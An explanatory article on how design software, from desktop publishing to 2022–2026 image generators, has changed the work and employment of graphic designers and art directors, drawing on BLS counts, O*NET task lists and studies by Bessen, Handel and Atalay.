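# How automation has changed creative and design jobs, and whether the art director title persists

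## Jobs, titles and tasks in design work

Graphic design combines type, photographs, illustration and other visual elements to convey a message on packaging, in a magazine or on a screen. It employs designers, illustrators, retouchers and layout artists and, in larger organisations, people who decide what the work should look like and when it is ready to release. The best-known title for these decision-makers is art director. Software has been changing all of these jobs for decades, but since 2022 anyone has been able to type a sentence and get a usable picture back. This raises the questions of whether designers have lost work to the new software and whether art directors still do the job their title describes. The evidence on both is easy to misread, for example by treating an occupation, a job title and a task as the same thing.

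### Occupation, title, task

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, defines jobs and occupations in its *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007). A job is the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, and an occupation is a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. Occupations are therefore statistical categories, and the United States has separate ones for art directors (code 27-1011) and graphic designers (27-1024). The international scheme has a group for graphic and multimedia designers but none named for art directors, so a country that publishes data only by the international groups has no separate figure for art directors.

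A job title is the name an employer or worker gives a job, and nobody regulates its use. A task is one piece of work within a job, such as retouching a photograph or approving a layout.

American statisticians classify workers by their duties, not their titles, so two people with the same title can be in different occupations, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* on the classification explains. One occupation can also cover several titles. In O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, O*NET OnLine's *Art Directors* gives a sample of titles that includes Creative Director, Design Director and Creative Services Manager. If every agency in the country renamed its art directors "design directors" tomorrow, the official number of art directors should not change. That number could also fall while the title remained widely used.

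When a job spans two occupations, the American rule is to classify the worker in the one that requires more skill or, if the skill requirements don't differ, the one that takes up more of the worker's time. A designer who gradually takes on an art director's duties can therefore appear in the statistics as an art director without being promoted.

Jobs in these categories can also be divided into production roles and direction roles. People in production roles spend most of their time making images, layouts or other assets to someone else's brief. People in direction roles spend most of their time setting the visual approach, choosing among options, supervising others and answering to clients. For example, a graphic designer who lays out a brochure and prepares the files for the printer is in a production role, while the art director who chose its look, sent back the first two versions and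 presented the third to the client is in a direction role.

The word "mainly" matters in both definitions because the two jobs overlap. The task list in O*NET OnLine's *Graphic Designers* includes conferring with clients and suggesting improvements to final layouts, which look like direction, while the art directors' list includes drawing custom illustrations, which is clearly production. The jobs differ more clearly in how often people talk face to face and make decisions. All of the art directors who answered O*NET's questionnaire reported face-to-face discussions every day, compared with 47 percent of the graphic designers. Among art directors, 47 percent said they make decisions every day, while 37 percent of graphic designers said they do so once a month or more but not every week.

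### What art directors do, and what creative directors do

The art director's job varies a good deal by industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Art Directors* describes the art director in American advertising as responsible for a campaign's overall look and for coordinating the designers and artists working on it. It lists five or more years in a related occupation as the experience expected of a new art director. British advertising uses the title more loosely. According to the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising's *Art Director*, the art director typically works in a pair with a copywriter, thinks up ideas with particular attention to how they look, and takes them to a creative director for approval. The Prospects careers guide *Advertising art director* gives starting salaries of about £25,000 to £27,000 for junior art directors and salaries of up to around £70,000 for senior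 ones. The title can therefore refer to a graduate's first job in London or a mid-career post in the American statistics, so a job advert for an "art director" does not by itself show whether the role involves directing other people.

Art directors in publishing oversee page layout and choose cover art. In film, the art director carries out a production designer's vision and manages the budget, the schedule and the construction of the sets, according to *Art director skills* by ScreenSkills, the British screen industry's training body. Software that generates pictures might speed up the sketches for a set, but it does not build one. In games, the art director sets the palette, lighting and visual tone and leads a team of artists, according to *Art Director* on the careers site Into Games. McGuire and Jenkins note in *Art Direction* that on a small independent game the art director may be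 the primary artist, while a large team usually has someone who specifies and approves every visual element.

A creative director usually ranks above an art director and covers more than the visuals. The IPA's *Creative Director* describes someone who is responsible for all of an agency's creative output and has typically been an art director or a copywriter first. According to Prospects' *Creative director*, the team below usually consists of art directors, copywriters and designers. In a games studio, the creative director has authority over story, gameplay and programming as well as art, according to Into Games' *Creative Director*.

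The distinction between art directors and creative directors is not firm, however. Into Games' shorter profile, also titled *Art Director*, describes the two roles as often interchangeable. Sources also disagree about who has the final say in an agency. The reference publisher EBSCO calls the art director the "executive decision maker" in discussions between artists and copywriters, while the IPA says the art director needs approval from someone more senior. O*NET counts creative directors as art directors but also lists "work with creative directors" as one of an art director's tasks.

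### The image tools, 2022 to 2026

Generative image tools make or edit pictures from written or visual instructions. OpenAI released DALL-E 2, the first to attract a mass audience, to a limited group of testers in April 2022, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API* dates Midjourney's public beta to mid-July and Stability AI's release of Stable Diffusion, which users can run on their own machines, to August. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, had its own generator, Firefly, in beta by spring 2023, according to Domus' *Midjourney and its alternatives* (2023). In March 2025, OpenAI replaced the DALL-E line with GPT Image, a model that edits images as well as generating them. The design service Canva released its first public image model in October 2026, according to Hale's *Canva launches Craft* (2026).

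People were making more than 2 million DALL-E images a day in September 2022, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week across its products, nearly 300 times as many. Neither figure separates commissioned design work from images made for personal use, so neither measures any effect on designers.

The newest products do editing and production work as well as image generation. On 10 November, Adobe (2026) announced an expanded version of its "Creative Agent", which customers had already used to retouch portraits in batches. It also previewed agents that run in the background to check quality and prepare content for different channels.

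### Replacement and task change

Replacement means paying for less human labour because a machine now does the work. Task change means that people in a job do different work, whether or not the number of them changes.

Automation can eliminate jobs, change the tasks within them, or do both. A retailer might have five production artists who cut out and retouch product photographs. If it buys a tool for the easy pictures and lets two artists go, while the other three continue with the difficult ones, it has replaced workers with hardly any change in tasks. If it instead keeps all five and asks for many more pictures, with the artists now spending their mornings writing instructions and sorting through results, their jobs have changed but nobody has lost one. If it lets two go and the other three become supervisors of the software, it has both cut jobs and changed the remaining ones.

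Task change and job loss need different evidence. A survey in which most designers report using AI shows at best that their tasks have changed; it doesn't measure how many hours of design work anyone is buying. A fall in the number of designers doesn't show how the remaining ones spend their time. Commentators who argue that AI "changes jobs rather than destroying them" often wrongly treat evidence of task change as if it refuted job loss.

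### A worked example

A hypothetical studio completes 100 projects a year, each taking 20 hours of production and 5 hours of direction, for a total of 2,000 production hours and 500 direction hours. It adopts a tool that cuts production time per project by 40 percent, to 12 hours. Faster and cheaper work brings in more clients, and the studio now completes 125 projects a year. Production hours fall 25 percent, to 1,500 (125 × 12), while direction hours rise 25 percent, to 625 (125 × 5).

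In general, if the tool cuts production hours per project by a share *s* and the number of projects grows by *g*, the proportional change in production hours is

(1 + *g*)(1 − *s*) − 1.

With *s* = 0.40 and *g* = 0.25, this is 1.25 × 0.60 − 1 = −0.25. Direction hours grow by *g* if each project needs as much direction as before.

How much extra demand would it take to bring production hours back to where they started? Setting the expression to zero gives 1 + *g* = 1/(1 − *s*), and so

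*g* = *s*/(1 − *s*).

If automation saves 40 percent of the working time on each project, the number of projects must grow by 67 percent (0.40/0.60) to keep the total working time the same. The required percentage growth is always larger than the percentage saved, and it rises steeply as the saving increases.

| Production time saved per project | Change in production hours if projects grow 25% | Project growth needed to restore production hours |
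|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 25% |
| 40% | −25% | 67% |
| 60% | −50% | 150% |
| 80% | −75% | 400% |

Whether clients would respond that strongly is an empirical question. In the example, total hours per project fall from 25 to 17. If every hour costs the same and the studio passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 32 percent, and clients would have to respond by ordering 67 percent more work.

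The same hours can also produce quite different statistics, depending on how the studio divides them. If different people do production and direction, the studio needs a quarter fewer production staff and a quarter more directors, and a count by occupation would show both changes. If everyone does both, a count of jobs would show only a modest general decline, because total hours fall 15 percent, from 2,500 to 2,125. It would take a survey of tasks to show that direction had grown from 20 to 29 percent of each person's time.

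The example's weakest assumption is that nobody automates direction. If a tool also cuts direction hours per project, the art director's gain shrinks. With 25 percent more projects, total direction hours fall once the saving per project passes 20 percent. Adobe's announcement is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because checking quality is part of an art director's job and Adobe now offers software that does it unattended. Customers can also choose whether to approve the agent's plan or let it run on its own. But Adobe is describing its own product, and insists that creators stay in charge, so the announcement is evidence of what is on sale, not of what work studios have handed over to software. Direction hours per project could also rise, because when a tool returns forty versions of a poster, someone has to choose among them.

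The other assumptions are less obvious but can matter as much. The 40 percent has to be a net figure, after subtracting the time people spend fixing the tool's mistakes. Projects have to stay the same size, but clients who learn that variations are quick to make may ask for more of them. The new work has to reach the studio, and a client with a Canva account may make the poster without hiring anyone, in which case *g* could be negative. Finally, a 25 percent fall in hours need not mean an equal fall in jobs. A studio can absorb it by ending overtime, dropping freelancers or not replacing people who leave, and only some of those choices reduce its staff.

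### The kinds of evidence

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment levels, projections and earnings by occupation. These figures can show whether the number of people doing a kind of work has risen or fallen nationally, but not why. One of the main American sources, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey (OEWS), also leaves out the self-employed, so it misses most art directors, because they work for themselves.

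Job adverts show changes in hiring sooner than employment counts do, and they can separate junior posts from senior ones. But an advert shows only that an employer intends to hire, and the employer chooses the job title. The data company Lightcast sorts these titles into more than 70,000 standard ones, and its *Understanding Job Title vs Occupation* acknowledges that titles are better for describing roles than for grouping similar jobs. Records from freelance platforms give prices and volumes for some of the self-employed workers whom OEWS misses, but they cover only the clients and kinds of work that those platforms attract.

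Evidence of how tasks have changed comes from task lists, surveys and interviews. Task lists go out of date, and O*NET's still includes pasting up layouts for typesetting among art directors' tasks. Exposure scores use similar material to rate how far AI could do an occupation's tasks, or how far people already use it for them. A high score indicates where to look for job losses, but it does not measure whether any have occurred.

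None of this establishes a cause. To look for one, researchers compare groups of workers, most often with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change among workers affected by the tools with the change among similar workers who were not affected. The result is more reliable when the two groups are more alike.

Measuring title persistence, meaning the continued use of a job title, requires several of these sources together. Adverts and online profiles can show how many people employers still call art directors. Researchers also need task surveys and pay data to find out whether those people still choose the images, supervise anyone and earn more than the designers around them, because a title can easily remain in use after all three have stopped.

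## How earlier design software changed jobs

Desktop publishing, which means producing finished pages on an ordinary office computer, spread after Apple released the Macintosh in 1984. It is the closest precedent for today's image tools because it automated much of the production work behind printed matter, and its effects can be traced over forty years. Most of the people who prepared type and pages for the printer lost their trade, and designers took over much of the remaining work. A new occupation between those two, the desktop publisher, emerged and then almost disappeared.

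### From the type shop to the designer's screen

*Out of Sorts* (Brown, 2022) traces how typesetting moved from handcraft to machinery and then to digital equipment between the 1880s and the 1980s. Even in the last years before the Macintosh, though, many people handled each page.

A designer drew the page and sent the drawing to a typesetter, who keyed in the text. In Naked Capitalism's *My Life So Far in Type (Partly, at Least)* (2024), a former advertising coordinator recalls a newspaper department where the typesetters' terminals punched each job into paper tape. An operator hung the tapes on phototypesetting machines and decided the order in which to run them. Compositors and paste-up artists stuck the resulting columns of type onto boards to make up pages. The designer marked corrections and sent the pages back for the typesetters and compositors to redo. After approval, a worker called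 a stripper cut and arranged film of the page for the platemaker, with a separate sheet for each colour. CreativePro's *More Print Than Not* says designers "just used to design", and they depended on others for prepress, the trade's name for the work between design and printing.

Page-layout software put most of these steps on one screen. The user could set the type, fit it around the pictures and see the page as it would print. Digital files could then go to platemaking, which left little for the stripper to do.

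Typesetters could have learned the software too, but page composition went to designers because of how corrections were made, according to Bessen (2016) in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*. A designer using the software could make a change and see the result at once, without sending anything back to the type shop, so it became worthwhile for designers to compose the pages themselves. James Bessen had developed desktop publishing software in the 1980s that showed users the finished page as they worked, according to Boston University School of Law's *Automation Doesn't Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020).

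Desktop publishing reduced total production time but moved some of the remaining work to designers. This was partly the opposite of what people often hope automation will do, which is free them from production so they can make the decisions. A designer who marked up a page for a compositor to correct was, in a small way, directing a production worker. With desktop publishing, the designer made the corrections. The art director's title survived this change, and the paste-up task still on O*NET's list dates from the older job. Art directors with image generators could likewise keep their title while taking on pictures that illustrators used to make.

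### Counting typesetters and designers

Official figures show a collapse in prepress work, but they do not form one continuous series. In the late 1990s the Bureau of Labor Statistics still counted typesetting and composing machine operators separately. Braddock (1999), in *Occupational employment projections to 2008*, expected their number to fall by 60 percent in ten years, the steepest decline among more than 500 occupations. The newer classification groups typesetters with other prepress technicians. Michael Handel's 2022 study for the Bureau gives 109,350 of these workers in 1999 and 29,990 in 2018, a fall of 73 percent. The Macintosh was already fifteen years old in 1999, so Handel's figures leave out any earlier losses. The Bureau puts the number at 24,700 in 2025, in a series that includes the self-employed, and expects 20,900 by 2035.

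Typesetting jobs had been good jobs, and the International Typographical Union set high standards for them during most of the twentieth century. In an interview in *As the Ink Fades*, Neuschatz (2017) discusses how the union lost its power as printing moved from the type shop to office workers' desks.

Graphic designers are much harder to count over the same period. In a discussion published by the Computer History Museum (2019), John Warnock, a co-founder of Adobe, put the number of American graphic artists in about 1983 at "like 275,000, something like that". He asked another participant, Jonathan Seybold, for the true figure, but Seybold didn't know it. Braddock's table for 1998 has no line for graphic designers. It lists 308,000 "artists and commercial artists" and 335,000 designers other than interior designers, and both groups include people who did other kinds of work. A growth rate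 calculated from Warnock's figure and a modern count of graphic designers would be unreliable, because it would compare a recollection of one group with a survey of another.

### A title that software created

Desktop publishers assembled text from writers and pictures from designers into pages. An old edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics careers handbook explains that they could build an entire newspaper page on the screen, including the artwork. In 1999 Braddock listed desktop publishing among the five fastest-growing occupations in the country. It was projected to grow from about 26,000 jobs in 1998 to about 44,000 in 2008.

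The growth did not last. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* lists 34,280 desktop publishers, and the May 2005 edition lists 29,910. The table gives later counts from OEWS and Employment Projections, of which only the latter includes the self-employed.

| Date | Desktop publishers in the US | Series |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,280 | OEWS |
| May 2005 | 29,910 | OEWS |
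| 2010 | 22,600 | Employment Projections |
| May 2020 | 7,090 | OEWS |
| May 2021 | 7,600 | OEWS |
| May 2025 | 3,350 | OEWS |
| 2025 | 4,600 | Employment Projections |

The OEWS figure for 2025 comes from Wagedex's *Desktop Publisher Salary* (2026), which republishes the Bureau's data. Based on OEWS figures alone, the occupation shrank by 90 percent in 23 years. The small rise in 2021 may be sampling error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021* gives a relative standard error of 13.6 percent, so true employment could easily have been between about 5,600 and 9,600.

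Desktop publishing technology created a specialist job when few people had the skill, and the job shrank as the skill became common. In 2008 the Bureau of Labor Statistics explained that workers in other occupations were learning to do desktop publishing, which left less need for specialists. The current edition of its *Desktop Publishers* still gives this reason, naming graphic designers, web designers and editors as the people who now do the work. It adds that organisations are publishing electronically instead of printing.

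Forecasters recognized the cause but badly underestimated its effect on employment. In 2008 the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected little or no change in the employment of desktop publishers up to 2016. A few years later, an archived edition of *Desktop Publishers* projected a 15 percent fall between 2010 and 2020, to about 19,300 jobs. The Bureau found 7,090 jobs in May 2020. That count omits the self-employed, but they made up only a fifth of the occupation in 2025, so they are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

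### Bessen on who gained and who lost

Bessen concludes that employment of typesetters and compositors fell and employment of graphic designers rose, because designers with computers replaced typesetters. He treats this as one instance of a general pattern, which he tests on American census data from 1980 to 2013. His sample has 317 occupations with consistent definitions, and he measures computer use with surveys that asked people whether they used a computer at work.

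Bessen found that occupations that used computers more also grew faster, by about 1.7 percent a year at the average level of computer use. But an occupation grew more slowly when *other* workers in its industry used computers, as would have happened to typesetters. Subtracting this effect leaves a net gain of 0.45 percent a year, or less than 5 percent over a decade. Computer use was associated with slightly more employment overall and considerable movement between occupations.

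His model shows when a neighbouring occupation loses jobs. Suppose software makes designers more productive. Printed matter becomes cheaper and customers order more of it, which creates work for everyone involved, including typesetters. But employers also have a reason to use designers in place of typesetters. Typesetting jobs disappear if this substitution outweighs the extra demand.

Demand can grow enough to outweigh large savings of labour. Bessen notes that machines removed 98 percent of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers rose. By the formula for the design studio, *s*/(1 − *s*), that requires roughly fifty times as much cloth. Demand for brochures may not grow in the same way.

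The regression's 1.7 percent is a correlation, since employers may have been quicker to buy computers for occupations that were growing for other reasons. Bessen answers that if computers caused mass unemployment, employment should have fallen regardless of other factors, and it didn't. That is a reasonable reply to predictions of mass unemployment, but it leaves open whether employment would have been higher without computers. He also excludes the self-employed, which matters for occupations like art direction.

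Some workers lost out even in occupations that grew. Bessen finds that heavier computer use went with wider pay gaps within occupations, and argues that new skills are costly to learn, so only some workers acquire them. He also wrote in a 2015 article for the IMF that the new design jobs needed different skills from the typographers' old ones. Growth in the number of graphic designers is therefore no evidence that the typesetters became graphic designers.

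### How far jobs changed under the same title

*The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2019) measures how job tasks changed, using the text of 7.8 million job advertisements printed between 1950 and 2000 in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. It counts words that refer to five groups of tasks. For example, "bookkeeping" and "measuring" count as routine cognitive work, and "planning" and "researching" as nonroutine analytic work.

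In every 1,000 words of advertising, the number of words for nonroutine analytic tasks rose from 2.9 to 5.5, and the number for nonroutine interactive tasks, such as negotiating and selling, rose from 5.0 to 7.1. Words for routine cognitive tasks fell from 2.0 to 0.9, and words for routine manual tasks, such as "operating" and "equipment", almost disappeared.

A change like this can come about in two ways, which a small example separates. Suppose half of all workers are designers, whose adverts use four planning words per 1,000, and half are typesetters, whose adverts use none. The average is two. If designers grow to three-quarters of the workforce and the adverts stay the same, the average rises to three, and the whole change has occurred *between* titles. If the workforce stays the same but the designers' adverts now use six planning words, the average also rises to three, and the whole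 change has occurred *within* a title. In symbols, with *w* for a title's share of workers and *T* for its frequency of task words, the change since 1950 is

Σ *w*₁₉₅₀ (*T*ₜ − *T*₁₉₅₀) + Σ (*w*ₜ − *w*₁₉₅₀) *T*ₜ,

where the first sum is the change within titles and the second is the change between them.

Atalay and colleagues found that 88 percent of the change over the half-century occurred within job titles. The collapse in manual words carries more than half of the weight when the five groups are added up, but this hardly affects the overall figure, because the share within titles is between 83 and 91 percent in every group.

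Adverts for some job titles changed more than others. In the 1950s, adverts for a "manager" most resembled those for a production manager, but by the 1990s they most resembled those for a coordinator. Adverts for real estate sales barely changed in fifty years.

Nearly 40 percent of the job titles that had been the most common in their occupation in the 1950s had disappeared by the 1990s. One was Linotype Operator, named after a machine that cast lines of type in metal. Offset Stripper, the title for the worker who arranged the film, became more common until about 1980 and then declined. Most adverts for a "web designer" appeared after 1998. Linotype operators and desktop publishers both took their titles from a machine or technique, and lost them when it became obsolete or commonplace. "Art director" refers to a responsibility, which may make the title more durable, though these few titles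 are weak evidence for a general rule.

The study's 88 percent figure is good evidence that jobs in general change while their titles stay the same, but it doesn't measure how much design jobs changed. The study's list of nonroutine analytic words includes "design" and "sketch", so an advert for a designer would score highly whether the work involved a drawing board or a Macintosh. The counts also depend on what employers chose to mention in big-city newspapers.

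### Occupations that experts thought were at risk

Forecasts of which jobs are in danger have a poor record. In his 2022 study, Handel collected 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had used as examples of jobs that robots and AI would take. They ranged from truck drivers and cashiers to lawyers and translators. Their combined employment rose by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6 percent for all occupations. Official projections to 2029 still showed growth, but at 1.6 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for all occupations.

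The study shows that writers on automation in the 2010s named many jobs as at risk that kept growing, and that illustration and graphic design were not among their standard examples. It can't show that designers are safe, because none of the 27 occupations was in design and the data end before image generators reached the public.

Handel also looked at the occupations with the largest losses. About 80 of 669 shrank by more than 45 percent between 1999 and 2018. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, equal to 3.8 percent of all American jobs in 1999, so he concludes that such collapses are too rare to support predictions of mass unemployment. But economy-wide figures can hide heavy losses in small trades related to design, such as prepress technicians and photographic process workers, who developed film and made prints. The number of photographic process workers fell by 78 percent, from 76,440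 to 16,680, as digital cameras replaced film.

### Is the past a guide?

Desktop publishing software arranged words and pictures that people had made. Someone still had to draw the illustrations and think of the design. Image generators make the picture itself, which is a serious reason to doubt the comparison between them and desktop publishing.

Handel describes a general version of this objection, then questions it. Older programs followed rules that programmers had written by hand, whereas newer systems learn, and can do work that nobody knows how to reduce to rules. Computers used to take over the routine parts of a job, such as setting a column of type to an even width, and leave people with the rest, such as sketching an idea for a poster. In the adverts that Atalay and colleagues studied, "design" and "sketch" belong to the group of tasks that grew while routine work shrank. Image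 generators now do some of these tasks, so they compete with people for work that earlier automation left to them.

Typesetting is a past case in which software produced the very thing that an occupation sold. Designers saw setting type as one step in production, but set type was the typesetters' finished product, and the new software made it. Most typesetting jobs disappeared, and the people who had been ordering the work took over what remained. Illustrators and retouchers who work to other people's briefs are now in much the same position as typesetters were. Art directors are closer to the position of designers in the 1980s, because somebody still has to understand what the client wants, choose among the versions and answer for the result.

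Bessen's distinction between partial and complete automation supports this reply up to a point. He compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 census with those of 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. But partial automation can eliminate most of the jobs in an occupation long before a machine can do every task in it, as happened with typesetters.

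The reply is weakest on who uses the tool. Typesetters lost their work to designers, who were professionals and could judge good type, but designers could lose theirs to their own clients. Bessen does not count this as automation, because the work passes from the producer to the customer, as when airline passengers use a kiosk instead of a ticket agent. Desktop publishing also moved some design work to office workers, and graphic design survived. But those workers still had to arrange the page themselves, and the results often looked amateurish. An image generator gives the client something that looks finished, so more now depends on whether clients can tell, and care, if a polished picture is also suitable.

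The timing may also differ. More than 100,000 people still worked in prepress fifteen years after the Macintosh appeared, so the survival of most design jobs four years after the first popular image generators would be weak evidence that those jobs are safe. Offices in the 1980s also had to buy computers and printers and train people to use them, while a client today needs only a browser. Desktop publishing is therefore a better guide to which jobs are in danger than to how quickly they will disappear.

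## Reading official job counts and projections

The United States had about 16,000 fewer employed graphic designers in May 2025 than a year earlier, a fall of 7.7 percent, while the number of employed art directors rose by 5.4 percent. Image generators had by then been open to the public for nearly three years. Production roles seem to be shrinking while direction roles hold up, much as typesetting shrank and design survived after 1984. The official figures are good evidence that designers lost jobs but weaker evidence that art directors gained them, and they can't show what caused either change.

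### Two counts of art directors

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives 53,070 art directors for May 2025, while WageDex's *Art Director Job Outlook* gives 140,200 for the same year. The smaller number comes from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey and the larger one from Employment Projections. Both use the same occupation code, and the difference is almost entirely self-employed art directors, whom only the larger number includes.

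OEWS is a survey of employers. Every May and November, the Bureau and state agencies contact between 186,000 and 189,000 workplaces to ask how many people work there in each occupation and what they earn. Part-timers count the same as full-timers, so a cut in someone's hours doesn't change the total. The survey leaves out freelancers who trade under their own names, because they aren't on any payroll, but it can include those who draw a salary from a company they have set up.

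Employment Projections includes self-employed workers, whom OEWS leaves out. For 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that there were 135,000 art directors, 62 percent of them self-employed. That leaves about 51,300 others, close to the 50,370 that OEWS found in May 2024. Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), a compilation of federal data on nine occupations, says the two programmes use different occupation definitions. For art directors, however, self-employment accounts for almost all of the difference between the two counts.

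Graphic designers are much less likely than art directors to work for themselves. Employment Projections counted 265,900 designers in 2024, according to the national figures in O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (OEWS, 2025), which excludes the self-employed, counted 214,260, so only about a fifth were outside OEWS. In 2024 there were 4.3 employed designers for every employed art director, but only 2.0 when the self-employed are included. Dividing the OEWS count of designers by the Employment Projections count of art directors gives a meaningless ratio, because only the second count includes the self-employed.

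A self-employment rate of 62 percent is surprising for an occupation that the Bureau defines partly by directing other workers. Freelancers have no employer to describe their jobs, so the count depends largely on how they describe themselves. Some lead teams on a client's project, while others may work alone and use the title "art director" to indicate experience or a higher day rate.

### Designers per art director

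The table uses OEWS counts throughout, so it covers employees only.

| May | Art directors | Graphic designers | Designers per art director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 29,350 | 178,530 | 6.1 |
| 2023 | 51,200 | 212,720 | 4.2 |
| 2024 | 50,370 | 214,260 | 4.3 |
| 2025 | 53,070 | 197,830 | 3.7 |

Most of the latest fall in the ratio comes from the loss of designers. If the number of art directors had stayed at 50,370, the ratio would still have dropped to 3.9, about three-fifths of the actual fall.

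The formula for the design studio can reproduce these changes. If jobs move in line with hours and nobody automates direction, a 5.4 percent rise in art directors and a 7.7 percent fall in designers would be consistent with 5.4 percent more projects and software that saved 12 percent of production time on each. But the same changes could also have happened without image generators, if agencies laid off junior staff and kept their senior ones.

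Sampling error matters much more for art directors than for graphic designers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a relative standard error of 2.0 percent for its 2023 count of art directors and 0.7 percent for its count of graphic designers. A range of two standard errors on either side of a count should contain the true figure about 95 percent of the time. If the errors were similar in later years, the ranges for art directors, roughly 48,400 to 52,400 in 2024 and 50,900 to 55,200 in 2025, overlap. The ranges for graphic designers, about 211,300 to 217,300 in 2024 and 195,100 to 200,600 in 2025, are far apart.

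The number of art directors could still have changed even though the ranges overlap, particularly as the two years share much of their sample, which makes the difference between them more reliable than either count. But the number fell 1.6 percent the year before and grew only 3.7 percent over the two years from 2023, so it is safer to say that the number of employed art directors held steady than that it is growing fast. The error margins also don't include mistakes in classifying workers or any bias from the third of workplaces that don't respond.

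The fall in the ratio looks less new in the longer series. About four-fifths of the decline since 2005 had happened by May 2023, when image generators had been mass products for less than a year. But the ratio fell by about 0.1 a year over those 18 years and by 0.5 in the year to May 2025. Neither AI alone nor the old trend alone easily explains both the early decline and the recent acceleration.

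Art directors account for most of the long-run change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2017* lists 38,110 of them, and their number grew by 34 percent over the next six years. Some of that growth may come from a wider definition. In 2005, the Bureau described the occupation as directing work for media such as magazines, books, newspapers and packaging. Its examples in 2017 were print, broadcasting and advertising, and by 2023 they included video and film. The code stayed at 27-1011 throughout, so checking for changed codes would not reveal these changes in wording. They don't affect the comparison of 2024 with 2025, because both years use the 2018 classification.

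### What a one-year change measures

The Bureau's figure for May 2025 combines six rounds of the survey, from November 2022 to May 2025. The figure for May 2024 combines the six from November 2021 to May 2024. Four rounds are in both, so a published one-year change comes from replacing the two oldest rounds with two new ones.

The arithmetic is easiest to see if the estimate is treated as a plain average of the six rounds. With *p* for the number of designers that each round would give by itself, the change from 2024 to 2025 is

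[(*p*_Nov 2024 + *p*_May 2025) − (*p*_Nov 2021 + *p*_May 2022)] / 6.

The yearly change in the published figures is a third of a three-year change, so it gives the right annual rate if the number of designers falls steadily. A sudden fall takes longer to appear in full. If employers had cut 12 percent of their designers in the summer of 2024 and then stopped, the published figures would show a 4 percent drop in 2025 and the full 12 percent only in 2027.

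The formula, applied to the actual numbers, implies that there were about 49,000 fewer designers in the two new rounds than in the two they replaced, which would be a loss of 23 percent in three years.

The Bureau's real method is more complicated, and 23 percent is probably too high. For every workplace without usable answers, the Bureau uses the staffing pattern of about ten similar workplaces, matched on features such as industry, area, size and survey round. It then scales each workplace to its latest known headcount, which comes from unemployment insurance records. The estimate therefore reflects the smaller headcount straight away if an agency halves its staff, but adjusts only gradually if the agency replaces designers with the same number of account managers. Part of the 7.7 percent may be recent and already fully counted, and multiplying that part by three exaggerates it.

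The rounds that were removed date from before Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were open to the public, and the rounds that were added date from more than two years after. The one-year change is therefore closer to a before-and-after comparison than its label suggests. But many other factors that affect hiring also changed between late 2021 and early 2025, and these figures can't be used to separate their effects.

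The data also stop early, two months after OpenAI released GPT Image and well before Adobe sold agents that retouch portraits in batches. Problems with Colorado's employment records may have affected the national figures for 2024, though the Bureau expects the effect to be marginal.

### Designers who went freelance or changed category

A designer who loses a staff job and goes freelance drops out of the OEWS count but is still working in the trade. This must have happened to some of the missing 16,430, but it is unlikely to have happened to all of them, because the group outside OEWS numbered about 51,600 in 2024 and would have had to grow by nearly a third in one year. OEWS can also understate a decline in the use of human labour, because it shows no change when a studio stops using freelancers but keeps its employees.

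Relabelling is the other common explanation. Nossi College of Art's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?* argues that design is growing, but in other categories, chiefly web and digital design, because the industry split the title to match the work. The college trains designers, so it has an interest in the answer, but the argument is reasonable. A designer who moves from brochures to app screens belongs in a different occupation, web and digital interface designers (code 15-1255). Employers also do some of this sorting when they match their staff to a list of occupations.

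Adding the categories together tests the argument, because a move from one to another leaves the total unchanged.

| OEWS count | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 214,260 | 197,830 | −16,430 (−7.7%) |
| Web and digital interface designers | 111,400 | 113,330 | +1,930 (+1.7%) |
| Both | 325,660 | 311,160 | −14,500 (−4.5%) |
| Both, plus art directors | 376,030 | 364,230 | −11,800 (−3.1%) |

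Relabelling graphic designers as interface designers can account for at most 12 percent of the net loss of graphic designers. Some may have moved up into art direction instead, but even if every additional art director and interface designer was a former graphic designer, that would explain only 28 percent of the loss.

The category that the college points to, which combines interface designers with web developers, lost 6,740 jobs, or 3.5 percent. The number of web developers fell from 78,860 to 70,190. The 7 percent growth that the college cites is a projection for the decade to 2034.

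The test can't detect designers who moved into marketing jobs that include some design, and it covers only one year. Relabelling could have mattered much more in the 2010s, when employers were creating many interface design jobs. A longer test is difficult because the classification had no separate code for interface designers before its 2018 revision.

All of these counts are American, and the ratio doesn't transfer easily to other countries. Data published only by the ILO's occupational groups don't count art directors separately. Counting job titles wouldn't solve this, because a British agency could have one art director for every copywriter but very few people in direction roles.

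### Pay after inflation

Graphic designers' median pay grew faster than art directors' between 2015 and 2025. Designers' pay rose 34.2 percent, from $46,900 to $62,960, while art directors' pay rose 28.0 percent, from $89,760 to $114,850. The reverse might be expected if clients and employers needed fewer designers and valued direction more.

Adobe adjusts both median salaries for inflation with the consumer price index, which rose from 237.017 in 2015 to 321.943 in 2025, a factor of 1.358. The 2015 median for art directors comes to about $121,900 in 2025 dollars. In real terms, the median fell 5.8 percent for art directors and 1.2 percent for graphic designers.

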